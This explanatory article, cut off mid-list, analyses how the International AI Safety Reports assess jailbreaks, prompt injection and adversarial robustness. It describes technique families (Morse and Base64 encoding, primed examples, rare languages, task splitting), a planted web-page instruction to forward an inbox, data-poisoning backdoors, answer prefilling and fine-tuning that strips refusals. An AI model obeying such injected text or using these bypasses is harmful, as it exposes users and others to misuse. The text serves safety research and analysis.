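# Jailbreak Resistance and Adversarial Robustness in the International AI Safety Reports

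## What are the International AI Safety Reports, and what do they mean by a jailbreak?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The editions cover what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the available methods reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the series from the start. The reports repeatedly examine how easily a person can get an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent.

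The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared body of evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the first full edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim report with contributions from 75 experts, appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts and appeared in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

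In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's writers explained that a yearly report was too slow, so they would issue shorter Key Updates between the full editions. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second is more relevant here because it focuses on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February 2026, with guidance from over 100 experts.

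### Who writes the reports, and from what evidence

Independent researchers write the reports and have full discretion over the text. More than 30 of them wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the UN and the OECD. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The industry reviewers for 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose safeguards the report assesses could also comment on the draft. The UK government states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition.

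The International AI Safety Reports make no policy recommendations. They describe what the evidence supports and where it is lacking, and leave governments to decide how much risk to accept.

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and some of its findings on jailbreaks rest on even older evidence. For example, the newest models in its chart of attack success rates came out in August 2025. Readers interested in a model released in 2026 will need another source.

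The other is the asterisk, which in the 2026 edition marks references published by a for-profit AI company, or with more than half of their authors affiliated with one. In the Second Key Update, half the authors is enough for a preprint. The asterisk is not a judgment of the work's quality. It appears often in the passages on safeguards; for example, both sources for the chart just mentioned have one. Companies have better access to their own systems than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial interest in those systems looking safe. A paper by academics doesn't get an asterisk just because a company funded it.

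### One request through a deployed system

The glossary of the 2026 edition distinguishes a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as filters and a chat window. People who use a chatbot are using a system. Here, a safeguard is any technical measure against harmful use or behaviour, whether inside the model or around it.

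Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb from household materials. In a system with a full set of safeguards, the request passes four of them.

The request first goes to an input classifier, a separate model that screens text and blocks or flags what looks harmful. If the classifier blocks the request, the main model never receives it.

If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, whose training is the second safeguard. Initial training on vast amounts of text gives a model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers add adversarial training, also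 called robustness training, in which they construct attacks that make the model fail and then train it to handle them properly. These methods change what the model does with its knowledge. Some developers also limit the knowledge itself by removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand. An attacker who gets a model to stop refusing gains little if the model never learned the answer.

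If the model complies anyway, an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user and can withhold it. Its job is somewhat different from the first classifier's, because usable bomb instructions have to include the actual steps, however the user disguises the question.

The fourth safeguard is account monitoring, in which the developer tracks a user's activity over time. Forty variations on an odd request in one afternoon suggest that the user is looking for a way past the safeguards, even if a single such request may mean nothing. The developer can then close the account. Monitoring may come too late to stop a particular answer, but it can limit how many attempts one person gets.

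Developers can also monitor the model's internal computations, or the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering. Using several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses, is called defence-in-depth. However, classifiers need extra computing power, and each added filter increases the chance of over-refusal, which means blocking harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's question about why certain compounds are unstable.

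Not every product has all four layers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so an outsider often cannot tell which layers a given chatbot has. The layers also depend on the developer or another company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without the classifiers and monitoring, and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

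### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input, written by the user, that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. The 2026 glossary defines jailbreaking in nearly the same way, as the use of prompts "designed to bypass safeguards" and obtain harmful content. The edition illustrates the idea with four techniques:

- The user writes the request in a cipher such as Morse code.
- The user opens with a series of harmful questions already answered, so that one more answer continues the pattern.
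- The user asks in a language that is rare in the training data, such as Swahili.
- The user splits a harmful task into parts that look innocent and asks about each in a separate conversation.

Many leading models now resist most of these, the writers add, though people keep finding new ones.

The Morse example shows how one trick could get past several layers of defense at once. An input classifier that cannot decode Morse would not detect the harmful request, and the model may have seen few refusals in Morse during safety training. The answer in the illustration is also in Morse, so an output classifier that cannot decode it could miss it too.

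Task splitting is harder to fit under the definition, because no single request in the series is one the model ought to refuse. Account monitoring may be the only layer that covers the whole series. The 2026 edition classifies task splitting inconsistently. One passage lists it separately from jailbreaks as a way around safeguards, while the table of examples lists it as a type of jailbreak. A figure for "jailbreaks" may or may not include it.

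Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. One may work for a single question and fail when the user changes the subject. A universal jailbreak, a term the glossary doesn't define, is a reusable method that defeats a system's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests, such as all questions about making a biological weapon. The difference matters in practice because someone planning a complicated crime needs many answers. They would have to find a new narrow jailbreak for each question, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be found once and can then be shared with people who couldn't have found it themselves.

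### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection, in the usual narrow sense, it is a third party who plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction on a web page for any AI that reads it to forward its owner's inbox to a stranger. The victim is an owner who innocently asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending email, to summarise the page.

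The safeguards described above are poorly suited to this case. Safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, but forwarding email is an ordinary request that is harmful here because of where the instruction came from. Closing the user's account would punish someone who did not write that instruction.

The reports do not consistently distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection as giving a model "specific inputs designed to circumvent safeguards", which also describes a jailbreak. They apply the term to a crowd-sourced collection of over 60,000 successful attacks from Zou and colleagues (2025). The text of the 2026 edition describes the same collection as adversarial attacks that make models break their companies' policies, but the edition's chart of success rates, which draws on the same work, is labelled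 "prompt injection". Readers who take that label in the narrow sense will assume the chart covers only planted instructions, which the reports' definition does not guarantee.

### Measuring resistance

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. The 2026 glossary defines "robustness" more broadly, as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, which covers accidents as well as attacks.

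The main way to measure it is red-teaming: authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The number means little without two further facts. The first is which attacks the testers used. A fixed list of old jailbreaks, some of which the developer may have trained against, will usually produce a lower rate than adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the particular defence in mind. The second is how many attempts the attacker had. The chart in the 2026 edition counts success within ten attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

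1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

so a rate of 50% within ten attempts would correspond to only about 7% per attempt. Both figures would describe the same system.

Real attempts are not independent, so arithmetic that assumes they are is misleading. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. It might fail at random on one request in a thousand, whatever the wording. An attacker would then have about a 1% chance of succeeding within ten tries and about a 63% chance within a thousand, so limiting the number of attempts would be a real defence.

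A model could also refuse every harmful request in ordinary language and comply with every one in Morse code. If one harmful request in a thousand is in Morse code, its average refusal rate is again 99.9%. But an attacker who knows this succeeds on every try, so limiting attempts doesn't help.

Average-case and worst-case behaviour are therefore different quantities. Average behaviour depends on the model and the typical mix of requests, and it is a fair guide to what happens when many people ask for harmful things without much effort. Worst-case behaviour depends on the single most effective input that an attacker can find. Attackers search for an unusual input that works, then use only that. A developer can raise the average from 99% to 99.9% by training away common failures without improving the worst case.

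The average failure rate is also easier to measure than the worst case. A tester can run ten thousand harmful requests, count the failures, and get a close estimate for requests of that kind. Sampling can't establish the worst case, because there are far too many possible inputs to search and the exception may be something nobody thought to include. A red team can prove that a jailbreak exists by finding one, but if it finds none, that shows only that those testers, with their skills, couldn't find one in the hours they had.

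## What has each edition said about how easily safeguards are bypassed?

The reports judged safeguards easy to bypass in May 2024 and harder to bypass by February 2026, though attacks still often succeeded. The interim report (Bengio, 2024) described the effort an attacker needs as "low to moderate", and the full report of January 2025 (Bengio, 2025) called it "only moderate". The later editions mostly give success rates instead. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the success rate of prompt injection was "falling slightly over time", but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The February 2026 report (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) said that attacks "have become more difficult".

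None of these statements has a formal confidence level, so the last column of the table lists each statement's qualifying words.

| Edition | Finding | Evidence cited | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | Attackers can weaken safeguards "with low to moderate effort", even after adversarial training; users get past them "with relative ease" | None for the first statement, two references for the second | "typically" |
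| Bengio, January 2025 | Attackers keep the advantage and need "only moderate effort"; new jailbreaks are "generally easy" to find | Three studies of models' internal workings for the first statement, none for the second | "on balance", "generally" |
| First Key Update, October 2025, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues | Three developers added safeguards because tests could not rule out help with biological weapons | The companies' own documents | A precaution, not a finding of danger |
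| Bengio and colleagues, Second Key Update, November 2025 | Prompt injection success is "falling slightly", but is still about half within ten tries | A chart of rates that developers reported | "slightly", "about" |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Attacks "have become more difficult"; success rates remain "relatively high"; worst-case progress "has been slow" | None in the executive summary; a chart from the same study in the section on safeguards | No qualifier on the first statement |

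### How much effort the early editions described

The small change from "low to moderate" to "only moderate" effort is hard to interpret because neither early passage gives a number of hours, attempts or dollars. The two phrases also refer to different goals. The interim report describes the effort needed to find inputs that make safeguards less effective, which could mean only that a model refuses less often. The January 2025 report describes the effort needed to make a model behave harmfully, a more demanding goal that could take more effort even against identical safeguards.

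Both editions also describe bypassing safeguards in blunter terms, using "relative ease" in the first and "generally easy" in the second. These phrases show no clear change over those eight months.

The interim report's evidence was mostly a collection of successful attacks. It cites two references for the remark that safeguards are relatively easy to bypass, and the same passage lists nine studies of attacks on models' safety protections. Bengio also described how ordinary chatbot users found jailbreaks before researchers began to study them. The developers' own red teams seem to have missed them at first. If people could find jailbreaks just by experimenting in a chat window, it probably took little effort.

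Some people had called for safety measures that would rule out all overtly harmful behaviour in all situations. Bengio noted that developers could not meet even the much lower standard of ruling out one specific harmful behaviour in foreseeable situations, such as when a user attempts a jailbreak. This is a claim about guarantees, and it would stay true for a long time even if safeguards improved. A developer could make jailbreaks a hundred times harder to find and still fail the standard if a single one worked.

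By January 2025, newer research, much of it on the internal workings of models, had helped both defenders and attackers. Defenders had learned to use the concepts that a model represents internally to help it resist attacks. Another study found that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way that is easy to exploit. Bengio judged that attackers still had the advantage, but suggested that further progress of this kind might favour the defenders of closed models, since outsiders can't examine a model's internals when its developer keeps the parameters private.

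The edition published thirteen months later reported that attacks had become harder to carry out, but also that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, had seen little use in the systems companies deploy. If so, most of the improvement probably came from something other than interpretability.

Both full editions include a table of jailbreak techniques. The January 2025 table listed five, including two that the 2026 table leaves out: hiding a harmful request inside a programming task, and leading the system towards it over several turns of conversation. According to the 2025 caption, the leading systems of the time already resisted most of the five, but Bengio considered new jailbreaks easy to find. The 2026 caption is almost the same, except that the claim is now about "many" leading models. Resistance to published jailbreaks was therefore not new in 2026, and it is weak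 evidence of how hard unpublished ones are to find.

### Extra safeguards against biological misuse

According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues a month later, the First Key Update, in October 2025, described how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each tested new models before release and could not rule out that they would help someone create a biological weapon. The three companies reported that they had therefore adopted stronger protections, including tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The sources are the companies' own documents about GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

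The companies acted because they couldn't rule out that their models could help make a weapon, though they hadn't concluded that the models could. Adopting a safeguard also doesn't show how well it works.

The episode still affects how to read the later findings, because some of the strongest new protections were a response to one kind of misuse. A model may now have a classifier designed to catch questions about dangerous pathogens, but only its own training to stop it from explaining how to hot-wire a car. If so, attacks may have become much harder for someone seeking help with a biological weapon but hardly any harder for someone seeking help with an ordinary crime. A general statement that attacks have become more difficult would obscure that difference.

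### One set of figures, several descriptions

The November 2025 and February 2026 editions both print a chart of success rates that AI developers reported, and both credit the study by Zou and colleagues, as cited by Anthropic. Their findings are therefore not independent, and they differ mainly in wording.

In November, Bengio and colleagues described success rates as "declining over time" in the highlights and "falling slightly over time" in the main text. They added in the chart caption that the rate "remains relatively high".

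The February edition's section on safeguards no longer includes the word "slightly" or the estimate of about half. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high, and a few pages later that attackers still succeed "at a high rate".

The executive summary of the 2026 edition gives no success rate for these attacks. It says they have become more difficult, although rewording a request or splitting it into parts still works some of the time. Someone who read only that page would probably not guess that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten tries, as reported in November. The February statement is about users in general, not just sophisticated attackers, but the change is not based on new measurements of how ordinary users fare, and it makes the problem look smaller than it did in November.

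"More difficult" is also an inference from the success rate. Suppose that attackers once succeeded 90% of the time within ten tries and now succeed 50% of the time (illustrative numbers, not taken from the chart). If each try were independent, its chance of success would have dropped from about 21% to about 7%, and the average number of tries needed would have risen from about 5 to about 15.

The 2026 comparison with the past and the January 2025 description of the effort can both be true. An attack that takes three times as many tries is more difficult, but typing fifteen prompts takes an evening at most, and most people would still call that moderate effort. Neither statement includes a direct measure of how far the difficulty has risen, such as the hours a skilled tester needs.

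A falling success rate is also consistent with the finding that progress on worst-case robustness "has been slow", since average resistance can improve faster than worst-case resistance.

### Training, and the layers around it

The judgement on adversarial training has hardly changed. The May 2024 and January 2025 editions both described it as "not sufficient by itself". In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged better methods for scaling it up, but still called it imperfect because attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. The February 2026 edition described AI systems as "persistently vulnerable".

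The editions also give the same explanation for why safeguards can be bypassed. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they fix the attacks they know about while attackers look for new ones. The interim report and the 2026 edition both compare this to a game of "cat and mouse". The interim report adds that adversarial training can sometimes make a language model less robust to attacks outside the training examples. The January 2025 edition says that adversarially trained systems are especially vulnerable when the input includes something other than text, such as an image.

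Descriptions of the safeguards around the model have changed more. In May 2024, defence-in-depth was largely a proposal. Bengio wrote that several independent layers "may be advisable", and that filters could significantly reduce some risks but could themselves be attacked.

By November 2025 developers were adopting layered safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues warned that sophisticated attacks designed to break each layer could defeat several layers together. In February 2026 they wrote that systems combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors were "increasingly studied and deployed". All three references for that statement are marked with an asterisk as work by AI companies.

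Attacks on deployed systems may have become harder partly because developers added filters and monitoring, not only because the models became better at refusing. The International AI Safety Report doesn't separate the two causes. The difference matters for open-weight models because a person who runs one at home faces only the safeguards trained into it.

### What supports the 2026 claim, and which systems it covers

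The sentence in the 2026 executive summary has no citation, and neither does the matching sentence in the key information at the start of the section on safeguards. The support for a decline in success rates is the chart later in that section.

Bengio and colleagues cite far more sources for the opposite point, that people can still get past safeguards. One sentence near the start of the section has ten references for jailbreaks, five for splitting harmful tasks into steps, and twelve for simple modifications to a model. Only three of those 27 have the asterisk, while both sources for the chart have it. AI companies thus produced most of the cited evidence that safeguards are improving but little of the evidence that they fail.

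The improvement may be real despite the imbalance. A researcher can show that a safeguard fails by publishing one successful attack, and an academic group can do that with access to a public chatbot. Demonstrating a decline requires running comparable attacks on successive models. Companies are better placed to do that, so independent repetition would be very valuable.

Bengio and colleagues cite the more than 60,000 successful attacks in the study by Zou and colleagues as evidence that models remain vulnerable. They also credit the study as the source of the chart that shows attacks succeeding less often. Both findings can be true, because even a falling success rate can produce many successful attacks if there are enough attempts.

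The finding that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow is less well supported than it looks. Three references follow the sentence, but they seem to support only its second clause, which is about the limits of safeguarding open-weight models. The report cites one of the three elsewhere for a similar point about modified models. The claim of slow progress therefore seems to be the report's own assessment of the field. It is plausible, since new attacks keep appearing, but the sentence gives no measurement of progress.

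The executive summary's claim about attacks isn't limited to particular systems, but the chart covers only major models shortly after their release, using rates that developers reported. It can't show results for models whose developers reported nothing, or whether a model became easier to attack in the months after its release as people found and shared new techniques.

Open-weight models are the clearest exception. Bengio and colleagues write that there are "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard them. In November, they had given the example of unlearning, a method that tries to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model. Researchers could reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Better defences against cleverly worded prompts do little to stop someone who can retrain a model this way.

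There is better support for a narrower version of the 2026 claim, that in tests allowing ten attempts, attacks have become less likely to succeed against newer models from some leading developers. It is uncertain how far this extends to other systems. Bengio and colleagues list the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and they note that developers differ in which safeguards they apply.

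### Is it becoming cheaper to get past safeguards?

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "some evidence suggests" getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. This seems to contradict the February 2026 finding that attacks are becoming more difficult.

The main evidence for the passage concerns a different kind of attack, data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material from which a model learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it produce undesired outputs in response to specific prompts. The attacker writes documents that link a particular phrase to a particular behaviour and places them where a developer is likely to collect them, such as on public web pages. When the developer trains a model on a huge collection of text that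 includes these documents, the model learns the link and produces the behaviour when someone later uses the phrase.

According to the highlights of the Second Key Update, some research shows that such attacks need relatively few resources regardless of model size. This may be surprising, because larger models usually learn from more text, so 250 documents make up a smaller share of it.

Someone attempting a jailbreak types into a finished system, sees at once whether it worked, and can try again, whereas a data poisoner has to act before training and may wait months to find out whether the documents had any effect. Defences against jailbreaks, such as refusal training and classifiers that screen requests, may miss a harmless-looking trigger phrase, although an output classifier could still catch a harmful answer. To stop the poisoning itself, a developer would have to find the bad documents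 among the training data. Data poisoning could therefore be easy in the same year that jailbreaks became harder, without any contradiction between the two findings.

In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues cite research on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of additional data. Models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning, too, requires the ability to change the model, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

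Even if both editions had been discussing jailbreaks, their statements could both be true. The 2026 finding implies that bypassing a system's safeguards takes increasing effort. The November claim is that this effort is falling relative to the effort of building and maintaining the safeguards. Both hold if the effort of building and maintaining safeguards is rising faster than the effort of bypassing them.

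For example, if the cost of an attack rose from $1,000 to $3,000 while the cost of the defences rose from $1 million to $10 million, the attack's cost relative to the defences would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 10,000, even though it had tripled. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since every classifier or monitor that a developer adds has to run on each conversation. The January 2025 finding that attackers keep the advantage also compares the two sides, so it can hold even as attacks become harder.

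The evidence for a falling ratio is weak, however. The 250-document result shows that one kind of attack took few resources when researchers measured it. Showing that the ratio has fallen would require an earlier figure for the same attack and the resources needed for defence at both times, and the passage contains neither. The claim that data poisoning "could require" far fewer resources than robust defences is suitably cautious. The 2026 section on technical safeguards repeats neither this comparison nor the 250-document result.

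Neither passage cites evidence that jailbreaking leading systems now takes less time or money than it did a year earlier. Such evidence in either one would put the two editions in conflict.

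## Why do trained safeguards still fail, even after robustness training?

Bengio and colleagues report that developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, yet in the same edition they call modern AI systems persistently vulnerable. Safeguards still fail partly because of how models learn to refuse, and partly because it is hard to train against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

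### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the text so far, and the next token is drawn from the likely ones. Initial training sets these probabilities by having the model predict vast amounts of existing text, which alone does not teach it to refuse harmful requests reliably. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models that had only this initial training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 69% of the time and Gemma-7B 85%.

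Safety training then changes how likely the model is to give different answers. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers, including refusals, and training makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from people's ratings of its own answers. The safety-trained versions of the same two models gave harmful answers 0% and 2% of the time.

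Both methods work from examples, so the model has no rule that covers every harmful request. Developers rely on it to generalize to requests that weren't among the examples. It usually does so when the requests are plainly worded, as those figures show, but a jailbreak is an input for which this generalization fails.

### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why the pattern fails to extend. One is competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and it can usually do all three. But a user can rule out a normal refusal by adding harmless-looking instructions about how the answer should begin or which words it may contain. The model then has to go against either its safety training or the rest of its training.

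To check that this was the reason, Wei and colleagues changed only the instructions. GPT-4 complied with 22% of a set of harmful requests when asked to start with a particular opening, but only 6% when asked to start with a simple greeting instead. It complied with 25% when given rules against the usual refusal phrases, and with none when the rules were reversed to encourage those phrases. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text. However, the set had only 32 requests, so the drop from 22% to 6% is a drop from seven requests to two.

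The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns some skills with few or no examples of refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Encoded requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand them. In this case the more capable model was easier to attack because it had a skill that its safety training did not adequately cover.

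Wei and colleagues found that combining several jailbreak techniques worked much better than using them singly. The best combination against GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of the requests, and the best against Claude on 84%. On both models, at least one of the 28 attacks they counted worked for each of the 32 requests. All 32 came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so they were the kind of request that the safety training was supposed to handle. However, the researchers checked only whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate, so the figures may overstate how much useful help an attacker would have got.

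Claude v1.3 also shows that training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak failed on it, including one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. But the training also caused some over-refusal, with the model rejecting even a harmless request presented in the same way, and it did not stop other kinds of attack.

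Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from the training goal itself. OpenAI based GPT-4's human-feedback training on a method whose goal included a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a term for predicting ordinary text, so training always had to trade safety off against something else. Mismatched generalisation would remain because larger models gain new skills, and safety training has to cover each one.

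This evidence is over three years old. It is also indirect, because outsiders could not inspect how GPT-4 or Claude had been trained. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and the causes of these failures "insufficiently understood".

More recent work has mostly extended the idea of mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training, and reports evidence that they can. A developer who had trained a model against each of ten techniques separately would still face 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. Many of these would probably fail or produce gibberish, but an attacker needs only one that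 works.

Bengio warned in the Second Key Update that as AI systems act more autonomously, people use them in more varied settings, and safeguards developed in training may not work in all of those settings.

### The four families in the 2026 report

The 2026 edition's table of jailbreaks has four families: encoded text, primed examples, languages that are rare in the training data, and split tasks.

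Mismatched generalisation can explain why both encoded text and rare languages get past safeguards. A model may have learned enough Swahili to answer a question but been trained on very few refusals in Swahili. This can also affect people who aren't attempting a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in underrepresented languages, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South.

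Primed examples fit competing objectives better, because the model has learned to continue a pattern and here the pattern is compliance.

Many leading models now resist most of these methods, according to the table's caption. This is unsurprising, because once a developer knows about a family of methods, it can produce training examples in bulk, for instance by translating existing refusals into Swahili.

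Neither explanation covers attacks that split a harmful task across conversations, because the model judges each request correctly. In the report's example, someone who wants to hot-wire a car asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another what each wire does. An owner repairing an old car might ask both questions, and a good chatbot should answer them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask one of these questions in a month and ten of them are thieves. A check that judges each request alone can either block all of them, including 9,990 innocent people, or let all of them through. Making the check more accurate would not help, since the thief and the mechanic may type exactly the same words. But if only twenty people ask the whole series of questions, including all ten thieves, then half of that group are thieves, so the series is much stronger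 evidence of bad intent than any single question in it.

Account monitoring can use that information in principle, but the user may open several accounts or ask another company's chatbot some of the questions. Bengio and colleagues note that some forms of misuse are hard for such monitoring to detect, citing the same work they cite for their split-task example.

To split a task, a person has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together. This may require less knowledge than it seems, because a model can do part of the planning. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got around safeguards by having models break down the harmful task.

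### Safety training that mostly shapes the first words

Qi and colleagues offered a different explanation. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and named this problem shallow safety alignment.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that the safety-trained Llama model began its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. The paper also tested the original Llama and Gemma models, which had no safety training, by supplying the opening of a refusal for them to continue. With the most effective opening, the rate of harmful answers dropped from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. In ordinary text, a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so even a model without safety training completes it. Safety training could therefore look very successful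 while changing almost nothing except the opening of the answer.

To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model token by token over a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, Q(v) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the two models agree completely. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the original model would.

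A model like this can still look safe in tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that first token. If these probabilities are, say, 0.001 and 0.9, the model gives the answer less than once in a thousand tries. But anything that gets the model past the first token raises the chance to 90%.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can write the first tokens of its answer, and some companies have offered this as a feature. The safety-trained Llama model gave harmful answers 42% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when they supplied forty. The same weakness makes safety training easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six parameter updates,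 and the largest changes were in the first few tokens of its answers.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the usual training methods never show a model how to recover once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with bomb instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on answers it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful content later in the answer that training could penalise.

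Two later papers look for the cause in the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to an imbalance in the training signal. An early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters behind it receive corrections from many parts of the answer, whereas a late token contributes only to its own prediction. On this account, the imbalance affects every standard training method.

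Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, put it down to predictability. A model learns little from a token that it already expected. After "I cannot help with", the original model already expects the rest of a refusal, so the later tokens in a training example teach it almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly that prediction responds to small changes in the parameters, is less than

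C√(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores for each token. With ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.2C, and with ε = 0.0002 it is 0.02C, so the more certain the model is, the less training can change it at that point.

The proof describes an idealised case. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the researchers argue only that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the bound equals C, which rules out very little. The researchers present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea.

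If predictability is the cause, developers could deepen the training with examples in which the refusal is surprising. If the cause is structural, better examples alone might not be enough.

Qi and colleagues had already tried something close to the first remedy. They trained the Llama model on 256 harmful requests, with answers that began with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switched to a refusal. Supplying the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer then worked 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. The model also became more resistant to two attacks that were not in the new training. One adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and its success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from 66% to 19% on another. The other varies the settings that govern how the model picks its next token, and its success rates fell from 55% to 11% and from 84% to 1%. The model remained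 almost as useful as before on harmless requests. These results fit the account based on predictability, since a refusal in the middle of bomb instructions is very unexpected.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard training did. Between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer, average suppression was still higher, at 9.0 on the paper's scale compared with 3.3 for standard training. The models also became better at resisting attackers who supply the opening of the answer.

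But depth may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short stretch of harmful text, even after a long refusal, could turn an answer harmful, because the model then continued the harmful text as consistently as it had continued the refusal. Ordinary chatbot users can't edit a half-written answer, so this matters mainly for models that people run themselves. Still, the finding suggests that a model would need to be able to recover at any point in an answer.

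When trained safeguards fail, the model apparently still has the information it needs to recognize harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, the model's internal state at that marker separates harmful from harmless text. The paper also reports that this separation becomes clearer the further the answer has gone. The model represents the text as harmful while writing it, but ordinary generation makes little use of that representation.

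Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, some from 2023, because these measurements require access to the parameters. It is much less certain how shallow the safety training is in the leading closed models of 2026.

### Adversarial training and its objective

Adversarial training attempts to find such failures and remove them. In its simplest form it is a loop:

1. Testers or a computer program search for inputs that make the current model comply with harmful requests.
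2. The developer pairs each successful input with the response that the model should have given, usually a refusal.
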